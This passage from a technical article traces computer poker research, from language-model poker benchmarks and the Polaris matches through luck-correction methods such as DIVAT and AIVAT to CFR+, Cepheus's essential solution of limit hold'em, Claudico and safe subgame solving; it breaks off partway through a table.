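Other tests have the models play each other, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier programs. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day event in 2025 against eight other chatbots. The event lasted 3,799 hands, according to tbreak. Even if results varied as little as they do in heads-up limit, the margin of error would be about 159 mbb/g either way, so the final order is weak evidence of which models were better. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* used 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables with 17 models. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, but only marginally ahead of two much cheaper models. In February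 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle had added a heads-up no-limit tournament to their public benchmark for language models.

The closest successor to the ACPC may be Husky Hold'em Bench, in which language models write poker programs instead of playing the game themselves. The programs then compete in a six-player tournament, which is repeated several times to reduce the effect of luck. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful programs, and that lower-ranked models tended to write ones that played too defensively.

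## Limit hold'em matches against professionals

In 2007 and 2008, the University of Alberta's poker group tested its program Polaris against professionals at heads-up limit hold'em. Polaris narrowly lost the first event and narrowly won the second. Both results were close enough to be due to luck, but eight years later a better analysis suggested that Polaris had been the stronger side both times.

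### The two events

People would remember the cards in ordinary duplicate play, so the organizers used teams of two. The teammates sat in different rooms, each facing a separate copy of Polaris, and played the same deals from opposite seats. Each match lasted 500 hands per player. A team won if it finished more than 25 big blinds ahead on combined score, and anything closer was a draw.

In the first event, held in Vancouver in July 2007, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played four matches against Polaris for $50,000, according to the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*. Polaris finished the first match 7 big blinds ahead, which counted as a draw. It won the second by 92.5 big blinds, and the humans won the third by 82. The last match ran past 11 p.m., according to Boyle's *Humans Beat Poker Bot ... Barely* (2007), and the humans won it by 57 to take the event. Over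 3,990 hands, they finished only 39.5 big blinds ahead, or about 10 mbb/g.

Polaris used strategies computed with CFR, from abstractions with only 8 or 12 buckets per round. The researchers could change its strategy between matches, and Laak and Eslami could compare notes. Polaris's one win came from an unusually aggressive strategy. Johanson recalls that the players found it much harder to face than the equilibrium strategy from the first and last matches, even though the equilibrium strategy used a card abstraction four times larger.

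For the 2008 event, the poker training site StoxPoker assembled seven specialists in heads-up limit, including Matt Hawrilenko, who was widely considered the best in the world at the game. Pairs from the team played two matches online and four in Las Vegas. Polaris now had five strategies, four of them aggressive, and switched between them during play to suit its opponent.

The humans won the first online match by 25.5 big blinds, the smallest possible winning margin, according to the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*. With two matches left, Polaris had one win, two losses and a draw. Michael Bowling, who led the group, said in *Artificial intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008) that the researchers had wondered how they had fallen so far behind. Polaris won both matches and finished with three wins, two losses and a draw. Over 6,000 hands,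 it won by 195 big blinds, or 32.5 mbb/g.

### How much the scores could show

Averaging the two players' results on the same cards gives a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb, compared with 5,000 for a single ordinary hand. After 500 duplicate hands, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 1,800 / √500 ≈ 158 mbb/g

either way. The biggest win in either event was 120 mbb/g, so no single match was statistically significant. The required lead of 25 big blinds over a match's 1,000 hands is only 25 mbb/g. Two equally good sides would exceed it in about three matches out of four.

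The combined results for each year don't show which side was stronger either. The margin of error is about 79 mbb/g for the whole 2007 event and 64 mbb/g for 2008, larger than the winning side's lead each year.

The swings could be large, as in the third Las Vegas match, where Mark Newhouse won 251.5 big blinds from Polaris while IJay Palansky lost 307.5 with the same cards in the opposite seats. The same deal could still play out differently in each room. For example, if one player folded before the flop and the other played on, the remaining cards mattered in only one room.

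### DIVAT: scoring decisions instead of winnings

One way to remove more luck is to judge how well the players bet. Billings and Kan's *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* describes a method for this called DIVAT (Darse's Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, after Darse Billings). After a hand, DIVAT uses both players' cards to compare the actual betting with a baseline.

The baseline is how two players who never bluff or set traps would have bet. They bet, raise or fold according to fixed thresholds of hand strength. On the river, for example, a player facing a bet of 2 big blinds into a pot of 8 folds roughly the weakest 20% of hands. When the real betting differs from the baseline, DIVAT calculates how much the difference was worth to each player, given their chances of winning.

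In Billings and Kan's example, Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. The flop is a king, a five and a three, which gives Alfred a strong pair. The turn is a ten, and the river is the four of hearts, which gives Betty a straight. Alfred loses 11 big blinds. The table shows the simplest version of the calculation, in big blinds.

| Round | Baseline | What happened | Alfred's chance of winning | Credit to Alfred |
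|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | Each puts in 2 | Each puts in 3 | 60% | +0.21 |
| Flop | Each puts in 1 | Each puts in 2 | 76% | +0.53 |
| Turn | Alfred bets, Betty folds | Alfred bets, Betty calls | 91% | +0.73 |
| River | Alfred bets, Betty raises, Alfred calls | The same | 0% | 0 |

Before the flop, the players put two more big blinds into the pot than in the baseline. Alfred's 60% share of that is worth 1.21 and cost him 1, so he gained 0.21. On the turn, Betty should have folded and given up the 5 big blinds she had already put in. By calling, she lost an average of 5.73. Alfred's total credit is 1.46 big blinds, even though he lost the hand, and DIVAT attributes the rest of his result to luck.

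An earlier tool compared each decision with the best play for someone who could see every card. It would have penalized Alfred for betting on the river, although he could not have known about the straight. Billings and Kan found that the tool favored cautious players, who reach the river with mediocre hands less often.

### Why the correction is fair

A correction for luck has to be unbiased, meaning that it doesn't change a player's average result in the long run. Corrections of the following form have this property:

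corrected result = winnings − sum over the cards dealt of [value after the card − average value over all cards that could have come]

Before the river card in Alfred's hand, each player had put in 7 big blinds, and Alfred would win with 40 of the 44 remaining cards. Ignoring further betting, his average result was (40 × 7 − 4 × 7) / 44 = 5.73 big blinds. The four of hearts changed this to −7, which was 12.73 big blinds of bad luck. Any of the 40 good cards would have been 1.27 big blinds of good luck. Over all 44 cards, the good and bad luck add up to zero.

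They would still add up to zero even if the value estimates were wrong, because the average uses the same estimates and the true odds of each card. Poor estimates remove less of the luck but don't favor either player. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues proved that a more careful version of DIVAT is unbiased. This version values a position by playing out the remaining rounds with baseline betting, and gives Alfred 1.19 big blinds instead of 1.46.

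Billings and Kan tested DIVAT on a match between a player who always calls and one who always raises, where neither has an edge. After 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 26 mbb/g. With DIVAT, the measured difference was 0.9 mbb/g, and the variance was lower by a factor of 5.5. They also analyzed an earlier 7,030-hand match between Gautam Rao, a world-class player, and PsOpti1, Alberta's first program based on approximating an equilibrium. The large swings in that match were almost entirely luck, but Rao played better after he gave up a very aggressive style that didn't work against the program.

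### Imaginary observations: every hand the program could have held

DIVAT doesn't use the program's strategy, which its developers know exactly. A method called imaginary observations, published in 2008 and included in Johanson's thesis, takes advantage of this. The opponent can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with a different hand. The method therefore averages the results over every hand the program could have held:

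estimate = sum of [*p*(*h*) × result with *h*] / sum of *p*(*h*)

Here *p*(*h*) is the probability that the program would have made those bets with hand *h*.

Suppose a program plays first in Kuhn poker and always bets the king but bets the jack only one time in three. If it bets and an opponent with the queen calls, the program wins two chips with the king and loses two with the jack. Weighting each result by the probability of betting with that card gives an estimate of (1 × 2 − 1/3 × 2) / (4/3) = 1 chip. The program gets this same credit whichever card it held, which removes the luck of holding one or the other.

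The method can also include points where the program might have folded, because folding would have ended the hand without further action from the opponent. It can score each imagined hand with DIVAT instead of counting chips. In one test between two programs, the standard deviation was 5,103 mbb for winnings and 1,935 mbb for DIVAT. Combining imaginary observations with a simplified DIVAT reduced it to 1,778 mbb.

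During the 2008 matches, Polaris used imaginary observations to estimate how well each of its five strategies would do against the current opponent. Those estimates were biased, partly because Polaris couldn't see the cards of an opponent who folded. The later analysis included everyone's cards, so it didn't have this problem.

### AIVAT: the program's own random choices

Good poker strategies choose some actions at random, which is another source of luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this as well as for the luck of the cards. It can treat the program's choices like cards dealt from a deck because the probability of each action is known.

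For example, suppose the program has the jack in Kuhn poker and the opponent has the queen. If both play the equilibrium strategies described earlier, betting is worth 0 chips on average and passing is worth −1. The program bets one time in three, so its hand is worth −2/3 of a chip on average. Betting is 2/3 of a chip better than that average, so AIVAT subtracts 2/3 when the program bets and adds 1/3 when it passes. AIVAT also averages over the cards the program could have held, as the imaginary observations technique does, and Burch and colleagues proved that the result is still unbiased.

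In tests on heads-up no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, so about a tenth as many hands were needed for the same precision. The best combination of earlier methods tested reduced it by 39%. These tests used rough value estimates from a very small abstraction, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack. Researchers later used AIVAT to evaluate Pluribus.

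### Reanalyzing the Polaris matches

In 2016 Johanson published a new analysis of both events that combined imaginary observations with DIVAT. The table gives Polaris's results in mbb/g, where positive numbers mean Polaris was ahead. The 95% margins in the combined column are calculated from Johanson's standard deviations.

| Match | Winnings | DIVAT | Combined method | Significant in Johanson's test |
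|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | +7 | −14 | +47 ± 53 | Yes |
| 2007, second | +91 | +81 | +62 ± 54 | Yes |
| 2007, third | −82 | +21 | +32 ± 58 | No |
| 2007, fourth | −57 | +5 | +65 ± 49 | Yes |
| 2008, online 1 | −25 | +40 | – | – |
| 2008, online 2 | +120 | +92 | +63 ± 61 | Yes |
| 2008, Las Vegas 1 | +5 | −12 | −4 ± 59 | No |
| 2008, Las Vegas 2 | −50 | −16 | +32 ± 54 | No |
| 2008, Las Vegas 3 | +56 | +46 | +88 ± 68 | Yes |
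| 2008, Las Vegas 4 | +89 | +87 | +127 ± 62 | Yes |

The combined method puts Polaris ahead in all four 2007 matches and in four of the five 2008 matches that Johanson could analyze, with three significant results in each year. The first online match is missing because a technical error destroyed the record of which strategy Polaris used for each hand. DIVAT alone produced no significant results in either year.

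Johanson used one-sided tests, which check only whether Polaris was better and so need less evidence than two-sided ones. The first 2007 match would not be significant under a two-sided test, but the other five significant results would. The matches together provide stronger evidence than any single match. Polaris's average lead was about 52 ± 27 mbb/g in 2007 and 61 ± 27 in the five 2008 matches, close to the 50 mbb/g that professionals aim for. These figures give little reason to think Polaris's edge over professionals grew between the two events, even though it lost the first and won the second.

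The results depend on only a few players. Polaris had its largest estimated leads in 2008 against Palansky, 149 and 177 mbb/g in the last two matches. Without those two sessions, its average lead falls to about 35 mbb/g, with a margin of error of about 30. Hawrilenko, the most highly rated opponent, played only 1,000 hands. Polaris led him by an estimated 77 mbb/g in the session that the combined method could cover, but the margin of error was about 90.

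The analysis also came from Polaris's own developers, and anyone repeating it would need their records of the program's strategies. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows why independent checks matter. By adjusting the value estimates for hands from the Pluribus experiment after seeing the results, Kim and Sandholm could make the same player appear to be a highly significant winner or loser. The proof that these corrections are unbiased assumes that the estimates don't depend on the results, so it doesn't rule this out. They therefore recommend setting the estimates before looking at the data. DIVAT predates both Polaris events, and Johanson reported the results of all three measures, so there is no particular reason to suspect this kind of tuning in the Polaris analysis.

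### Ahead of professionals, but far from perfect

Polaris was probably better than Laak and Eslami in 2007, but it was far from equilibrium. Bowling and colleagues put its exploitability at 276 mbb/g, more than five times its estimated lead over the two players. The 2008 version had an exploitability of 235 mbb/g. Exploitability describes a single fixed strategy, and Polaris used several, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the professionals could have won.

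Even Cepheus, the nearly perfect program that Bowling and colleagues later built, won only 26 mbb/g from the 2007 version and 22 from the 2008 version, because it played close to equilibrium and didn't target their weaknesses. The professionals had to find those weaknesses during play, and their scores were little help because one player's winnings over 500 hands have a margin of error of about 438 mbb/g. A player whose strategy won 276 mbb/g on average could not have told from a single match that it was working.

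## How heads-up limit hold'em was essentially solved

Polaris could beat professionals but could still have lost to a perfect opponent. To solve heads-up limit hold'em, researchers needed a strategy that nobody could beat in the long run. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer doubted that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game. In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. It was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved, apart from games simple enough to solve without a computer.

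### What counts as solved

Victor Allis, who solved Connect Four in 1988, later defined three levels of solution. Ultra-weakly solving a game means finding its value, the result of perfect play from the start. Weakly solving it also requires a strategy for each player that secures at least that value and that a computer can follow with reasonable resources. In Kuhn poker, the value of −1/18 of an ante is an ultra-weak solution, and the equilibrium probabilities for betting and calling are a weak solution.

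Strongly solving a game requires a perfect strategy from every legal position, including those reached only by mistake. Bowling and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't work for poker, because a position in the middle of a hand has no single value.

A weak solution of hold'em would, strictly speaking, be an exact equilibrium, but CFR only gets closer and closer to one. Bowling and colleagues therefore called a game "essentially weakly solved" if a human lifetime of play could not show, with 95% confidence, that the strategy was imperfect. They imagined an opponent who plays the best response without a single error, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to

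200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

The standard deviation of one hand is about 5,000 mbb. One time in 20, the opponent's average winnings will fall at least 1.64 standard errors below their true value, which is

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

An opponent with a true edge of 1.05 mbb/g therefore has a one-in-20 chance of finishing the 70 years behind. Bowling and colleagues rounded the edge down to 1 mbb/g and used that as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved.

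### CFR+

The Alberta group had already failed to reach this threshold with abstractions, even using CFR-BR. According to Johanson, they then tried CFR-D, a method that Neil Burch developed for solving a game in separate pieces. It needed far less memory but too much computation. The group succeeded with CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer from Finland, published in 2014.

CFR+ follows the same basic steps as CFR. The most important difference, according to Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, is in how it stores regrets. Under ordinary regret matching, an action's total regret can fall far below zero, and the player won't use the action again until the total has climbed all the way back. CFR+ replaces this with regret-matching+, which resets any negative total to zero after each iteration:

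*Q*ₜ(*a*) = max(0, *Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *r*ₜ(*a*))

Here *r*ₜ(*a*) is the regret for action *a* from iteration *t* alone. The player chooses actions in proportion to *Q*.

In the earlier example, actions A, B and C had regrets of 3, 1 and −2. CFR+ would store C's total as 0 instead of −2, which makes no difference to the player's next choice. Now suppose C starts paying one chip while A and B pay nothing.

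| Iterations since C improved | CFR: total for C | CFR: chance of choosing C | CFR+: total for C | CFR+: chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 1.8 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 20% | 2.5 | 46% |

The player returns to C after one good result with CFR+, but only after three with CFR. If C's regret had been −2,000, CFR would have taken 2,001 iterations and CFR+ still only one.

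In the earlier run of CFR on Kuhn poker, the same delay kept the second player calling with the queen. The regret for folding was still about −0.42 after the fourth iteration. If that one decision had used regret-matching+, the second player would have folded 40% of the time in the fifth iteration.

CFR+ makes three other changes:

- The players update in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new strategy instead of the old one.
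- Each iteration covers the whole game tree, whereas most versions of CFR for large games sample only part of it.
- The average strategy gives iteration *t* a weight of *t*.

For Cepheus, the researchers used the strategy from the last iteration of CFR+ as their solution, because they had noticed that the current strategy's exploitability regularly approached zero with CFR+, unlike with CFR. They also computed an average strategy during the run but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

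### What is proved about CFR+

Tammelin and colleagues proved that regret-matching+ has the same worst-case regret bound as regret matching, and that the weighted average strategy of CFR+ approaches equilibrium at the same 1/√*T* rate as CFR. Brown and Sandholm note that the best known bound for CFR+ is twice CFR's. For a game as large as limit hold'em, both bounds are far too loose to be useful.

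The original proof also had a gap. It relied on the theorem that low regret for both players means low exploitability, but that theorem assumes the players update at the same time. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm pointed this out in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (2018).

Their counterexample is a game in which each player picks 0 or 1, and the first player wins a point if both pick 1. Suppose both players alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. If they update in turn, the second player measures regret against the first player's next choice, which is the opposite of the current one, and neither player has any regret. But on average each picks 1 half the time, which is far from equilibrium because the second player should never pick 1.

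Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) repaired the proof in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*. They showed that the theorem still holds when the players take turns updating their strategies, provided that an update never makes the first player's strategy worse against the opponent's current one. They then proved that CFR and CFR+ meet this condition, which restored the original bound.

These proofs concern the average strategy, so none of them covers Cepheus, which plays the last one. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023), Cai, Farina and colleagues tested regret-matching+ on a game with three actions per player and payoffs between −4 and 3. After 100,000 iterations, the current strategies were still exploitable, with a combined gap of around 0.1, and updating the players in turn did not fix the problem. The case for Cepheus therefore rests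 on measuring its exploitability directly with a best-response calculation, which gives an exact answer regardless of how the researchers found the strategy.

### How much faster it is in practice

In experiments, CFR+ is much faster than its guarantee suggests. Tammelin and colleagues compared it with CFR on a version of matching pennies, which has two actions per player, and on random games with 1,000 actions per player. The table shows how many iterations each algorithm needed.

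| Game | Target exploitability | CFR | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.001 | 3,539 | 343 |
| Random games | 0.001 | 510 | 83 |
| Random games | 0.0001 | More than 10,000 | 331 |
| Random games | 0.000001 | – | 4,836 |

In the random games, CFR+ took four times as many iterations to reach 0.0001 as to reach 0.001, whereas a 1/√*T* rate would require a hundred times as many. An iteration of CFR+ on the full tree takes much longer than a sampled iteration of CFR, but Bowling and colleagues found that CFR+ needed considerably less computation overall than the best sampling methods of the time.

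Tammelin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They proved that regret-matching+ does well even compared with a player who switches actions a few times, while regret matching can do very badly. Suppose action A pays one chip and action B pays nothing for 1,000 iterations, and then the payoffs swap. A player using regret matching keeps choosing A for the next 1,000 iterations and misses out on 1,000 chips. A player using regret-matching+ switches completely to B after two iterations and misses out on only 1⅓ chips. In self-play the best action keeps changing as the opponent improves, so switching quickly should help.

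Researchers still do not fully understand why CFR+ is so fast. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) reports that regret-matching+ converges no faster than 1/√*T* in the worst case, so no proof can give it a better rate in every zero-sum game. An explanation would have to identify what makes games like poker easier.

Much of the speed comes from updating the players in turn, which routinely makes these algorithms 10 to 100 times faster. Prediction alone doesn't explain the gain, though one popular explanation is that seeing the opponent's new strategy works like predicting their next move. Li and Huang (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* They gave a predictive algorithm the same information about the opponent's new strategy, which it used only to choose the next strategy and did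 not add to the stored regrets. On a family of games with two actions per player, its final error was 5 to 154 times larger than with turn-taking.

*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a 1/*T* convergence rate for two variants of regret-matching+ in which players update in turn. Both variants add a prediction of the next iteration, and one gives that prediction half its usual weight. The paper also constructs a game in which the half-weight variant's current strategy reaches equilibrium when players take turns but not when they update simultaneously. These results support turn-taking, but they don't cover Cepheus's algorithm, which makes no predictions.

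### Fitting the game onto a cluster

The largest abstraction solved with CFR by 2012 had 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets, about 1/360 as many as the full game has after merging equivalent suits. With four bytes per number, the regrets and average strategy for the full game would take 262 TB. (Johanson's thesis gives 523 TB, which is what eight-byte numbers would need.) The group's cluster had 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, 32 GB of memory and a 1 TB disk, so it could hold only 200 TB on disk and 6.4 TB in memory.

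The researchers therefore compressed the data with a method that Tammelin designed for poker. The program first multiplied each regret by a scaling factor and dropped the fraction. With a factor of 4, for example, a regret of 3.14 becomes 12, which stands for 3. It then placed similar shared cards and private hands next to each other, predicted each number from earlier ones, and stored only the prediction error. A run of 12, 13, 13, 12 might become 12, +1, 0, −1, which takes less space because small numbers keep recurring.

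Compression made the regrets about 13 times smaller, reducing them to just under 11 TB. The average strategy shrank even more, to about 6 TB. The often-quoted reduction from 262 TB to 11 TB comes partly from compression and partly from leaving out the average strategy, which was half of the original total.

Johanson had to choose the scaling factor carefully. In tests on Rhode Island hold'em, Tammelin and colleagues tried eleven factors between 0.25 and 64. Large factors used more memory, but with four of the factors the rounding was so coarse that the strategy failed to reach 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations. A factor that was slightly too small could also use more memory, because the algorithm took longer to converge and the regrets kept growing.

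The group also had to divide the work among 200 computers. There are 63 ways to bet through the first two rounds without anyone folding. Multiplying that by the 1,755 different flops gives 110,565 subgames, each covering the last two rounds of a hand. One computer handled the first two rounds, and the other 199 shared the subgames, about 556 each.

In each iteration, the first computer sent out the probability that each player would reach each subgame with each pair of cards. The others loaded their subgames from disk, decompressed them a piece at a time, updated them, compressed them again and sent back the counterfactual values. The network carried only about 2 GB per iteration, and using disks instead of memory added about 5% to the running time. This arrangement suits CFR+, which updates everything in order. A sampling method would jump around the tree, so the computers would spend much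 of their time decompressing data to change only a few numbers.

The group ran 1,579 iterations, averaging 61 minutes each, in 68.5 days on 4,800 cores, for a total of 900 core-years. It later released the code under an open-source licence (Computer Poker Research Group, 2017).

### The solution

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, just under the threshold. The lowest figure the group had reached with an abstraction was 26.6.

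The best-response calculation also bounds the value of the game. On average, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer and loses at most 89.7 mbb/g in the other seat, even against a perfect opponent. Perfect play by both sides must therefore give the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. Players had long believed that the dealer has the advantage, and this proved it. The advantage is so large that a professional with a typical edge of 50 mbb/g would probably lose money if the opponent were always the dealer.

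Players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever limp, meaning just call as the first action of a hand. The argument against limping is that a raise might make the opponent fold immediately. Cepheus limps only 0.06% of the time, and no more than 0.5% with any particular hand. Even these limps may not be part of perfect play, since Cepheus only approximates it.

Cepheus also differs from strong human players in other ways. Some experts make the last allowed raise before the flop with many different hands, but Cepheus almost never does as the dealer, even with a pair of aces. In the other seat, it folds fewer hands than most people do when the dealer raises, and it re-raises more often with small pairs such as threes and fours. Bryce Paradis, a former professional specialist in the game, helped the researchers find these differences. They don't necessarily show that the experts were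 wrong, because a different equilibrium might play some of these hands differently.

### Playing against the public

Visitors to the project's website could play against Cepheus in matches of 100 hands. Bowling and colleagues report that 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands over two years, and that Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g. But only about a fifth of the players finished even one match, so the result is weak evidence of how Cepheus does against good players.

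Picking out the good players was difficult because those with the best results would mostly have been the luckiest. The researchers kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and divided each player's hands into two sets. They ranked the players on the first set, split them into five equal groups, and used the second set to measure how each group did. A player who got into the top group through luck would have only average luck in the second set.

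Cepheus won 225 mbb/g from the lowest-ranked group, then 195, 119, 106 and 87 from the highest. Even the best group lost more than the professional benchmark of 50 mbb/g, but that group was only the top fifth of the website's regular visitors, and the researchers did not identify any professionals in it. How much Cepheus would win from the world's best players is unknown, though on average they could not win more than 0.986 mbb/g from it.

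### Is the game really solved?

Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that solved checkers, slightly exaggerated when he called the result "computer perfection" in *Poker Perfection* (2015). A perfect opponent who knew Cepheus's strategy would win about a fifth of a cent per hand with a big blind of $2. After 70 years of play, this opponent would be ahead by about 60,000 big blinds on average. The standard deviation would be about 39,000 big blinds, so the opponent would have a 6% chance of being behind.

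The lifetime standard is also somewhat arbitrary. Two perfect players using the duplicate format from the Polaris matches could detect an edge of 1 mbb/g in about ten years. A computer playing 1,000 hands a second would get through a human lifetime of poker in 17 hours. Bowling and colleagues could reasonably have chosen a stricter threshold, and running the solver for longer might have met it, though rounding in the stored regrets would eventually have limited further improvement.

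Even so, "essentially solved" seems a fair description. Solutions to large games with hidden information are usually approximate, because the strategies consist of probabilities rather than single best moves. The researchers also calculated the remaining error exactly instead of inferring it from a lack of defeats. Even if 1 mbb/g is too generous a threshold, no opponent can win more than 0.986 mbb/g on average against the strategy.

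Cepheus doesn't win as much as it could from weak players, as its modest winnings from Polaris show. This is another objection to calling the game solved, but solving a game only requires a strategy that secures the game's value.

Cepheus may not take full advantage of mistakes, even those that an equilibrium strategy could exploit. If a good opponent would never allow a certain situation, a strategy can play badly there without becoming more exploitable. An opponent who blundered into that situation might win back part of what the blunder cost. Game theorists have defined stricter kinds of equilibrium that rule out some of this bad play, and Johanson lists them as a subject for future work.

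## Solving the rest of the hand during play: Libratus and DeepStack

In early 2015 limit hold'em was essentially solved, but people still played heads-up no-limit better than programs did. The best no-limit programs mostly looked up stored strategies from abstractions, and that spring four professionals beat the strongest of them, Claudico. Less than two years later, DeepStack and Libratus both defeated professionals by working out much of their strategy during the hand.

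### Claudico's loss

Ganzfried (2015), who built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon with Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. From April 24 to May 8, 2015, four leading heads-up specialists each played 20,000 hands against the program at a Pittsburgh casino. They played in pairs, in the same duplicate format as the Polaris matches. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 92 mbb/g, although many later papers give 91.

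*Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) lists the individual results. Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips, Doug Polk 213,671 and Dong Kim 70,491, while Jason Les lost 80,482.

Claudico, an improved version of the 2014 competition winner Tartanian7, made some of its worst mistakes when translating bets. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but acted as if it had put in about 7,000, because it had rounded the opponent's raise down to a smaller size. It then folded an ace and a four of the same suit. The hand was worth calling with about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had a 33% chance against the opponent's pair of nines. In another hand, it treated a raise as a call, which its translation rule did about 3% of the time for a raise of that size. It later folded a strong hand with three-quarters of its chips already in the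 pot. Polk thought these translation errors were Claudico's biggest weakness.

Unlike Tartanian7 in competition, Claudico solved the rest of the hand afresh on the river, using the true size of the pot. Polk told Ganzfried that this was the strongest part of its play. However, the solver grouped hands by their chance of winning and did not account for which cards they took away from the opponent. Claudico once bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with three spades showing and no spade of its own. A weak hand containing a spade would have been a better choice, because holding a spade makes it less likely that the opponent has a flush. Partway through the match, the developers removed very large bets from the river solver. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been making money with those bets.

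### Was it a tie?

Carnegie Mellon announced a "statistical tie," and Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported a statistical draw. In the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015), Polk objected that the researchers would not have called the result a tie if the program had been ahead.

Ganzfried calls the result a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If he used a two-sided test, the standard error was between about 47 and 56 mbb/g. A program as good as its opponents would then have lost by at least the observed margin 2.5% to 5% of the time.

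Polk's objection seems right. A result just short of the usual threshold leaves some room for luck, but it is not evidence that the two sides were equal. The best estimate of Claudico's loss rate is still 92 mbb/g, nearly twice the edge professionals aim for. Some matches between top humans have been more lopsided, though. Ganzfried mentions that Polk once beat another specialist, Ben Sulsky, by 247 mbb/g over 15,000 hands.

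### Why a subgame can't be solved alone

A natural next step was to start solving before the river. In hold'em, a subgame is everything that can follow from a given sequence of bets and shared cards, including every pair of private cards the players might hold. A poker program cannot evaluate a subgame in isolation.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. The first player sees how a coin landed and either sells it or plays on. Selling is worth $0.50 if the coin is heads and −$0.50 if it is tails. If the first player plays on, the second player has to guess how the coin landed without seeing it. The first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

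If the second player guesses heads with probability *h*, playing on is worth 1 − 2*h* dollars to the first player with heads and 2*h* − 1 with tails. When *h* is 25%, these values are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as the first player could get by selling, so the first player averages zero. If the second player always guessed heads, the first player would sell heads, play tails and average $0.75. Always guessing tails would let the first player average $0.25.

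If the two selling prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time instead of 25%, even though the guessing itself hasn't changed. The right strategy in the subgame depends on what the first player could have earned outside it.

Claudico's river solver dealt with this by assuming that both players had followed the blueprint up to that point. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving. Suppose that in the blueprint for Coin Toss, the first player plays on 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails. When the first player plays on, the coin is heads 60% of the time, so the unsafe solution is always to guess heads. A first player who notices this can always sell with heads and always play on with tails, for an average of $0.75.

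### Giving the opponent a way out

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, gave the first method for solving subgames separately without losing the guarantee for the whole game. They used it in CFR-D, a memory-saving algorithm that the Alberta group later tried on limit hold'em. As *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) explains, CFR-D runs CFR on only the early part of the game. At each iteration, it solves the subgames that follow, based on how likely each player is to reach them with each hand, but doesn't store the subgame strategies.

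A program that has discarded those strategies can rebuild them when needed with a method called re-solving. For each hand the opponent could hold, the program stores the value the opponent could get from the subgame against the old strategy. It then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent sees their hand and can either take that value or play on. The program can always play its old strategy, so the opponent gains nothing by playing on. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the old one, whatever the opponent did earlier.

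In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for Coin Toss, the second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives the first player $1. Playing on is therefore worth $0 to the first player with heads and $0.50 with tails. In re-solving, the first player can take these amounts instead of playing on. If the second player stops forfeiting, guessing heads with any probability between 50% and 75% gives the first player no more than these amounts. The blueprint also meets this condition, so re-solving might not improve on it.

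A later method, Maxmargin, chooses the strategy that makes the opponent's smallest shortfall below the limits, across all the hands they might have, as large as possible. In Coin Toss, it guesses heads 62.5% of the time, which leaves the first player $0.25 below each limit.

Brown and Sandholm then noticed that some of the limits are stricter than necessary. Under the blueprint, a first player with heads can sell for $0.50 or play on in a game worth nothing. The second player can therefore let playing on become worth up to $0.50 without giving the first player a reason to choose it. Raising the limit for heads to $0.50 widens the safe range to between 25% and 75%, which includes the perfect strategy.

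| How the second player chooses | Chance of guessing heads | First player's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (tails 25%, forfeit 25%) | $0.50 |
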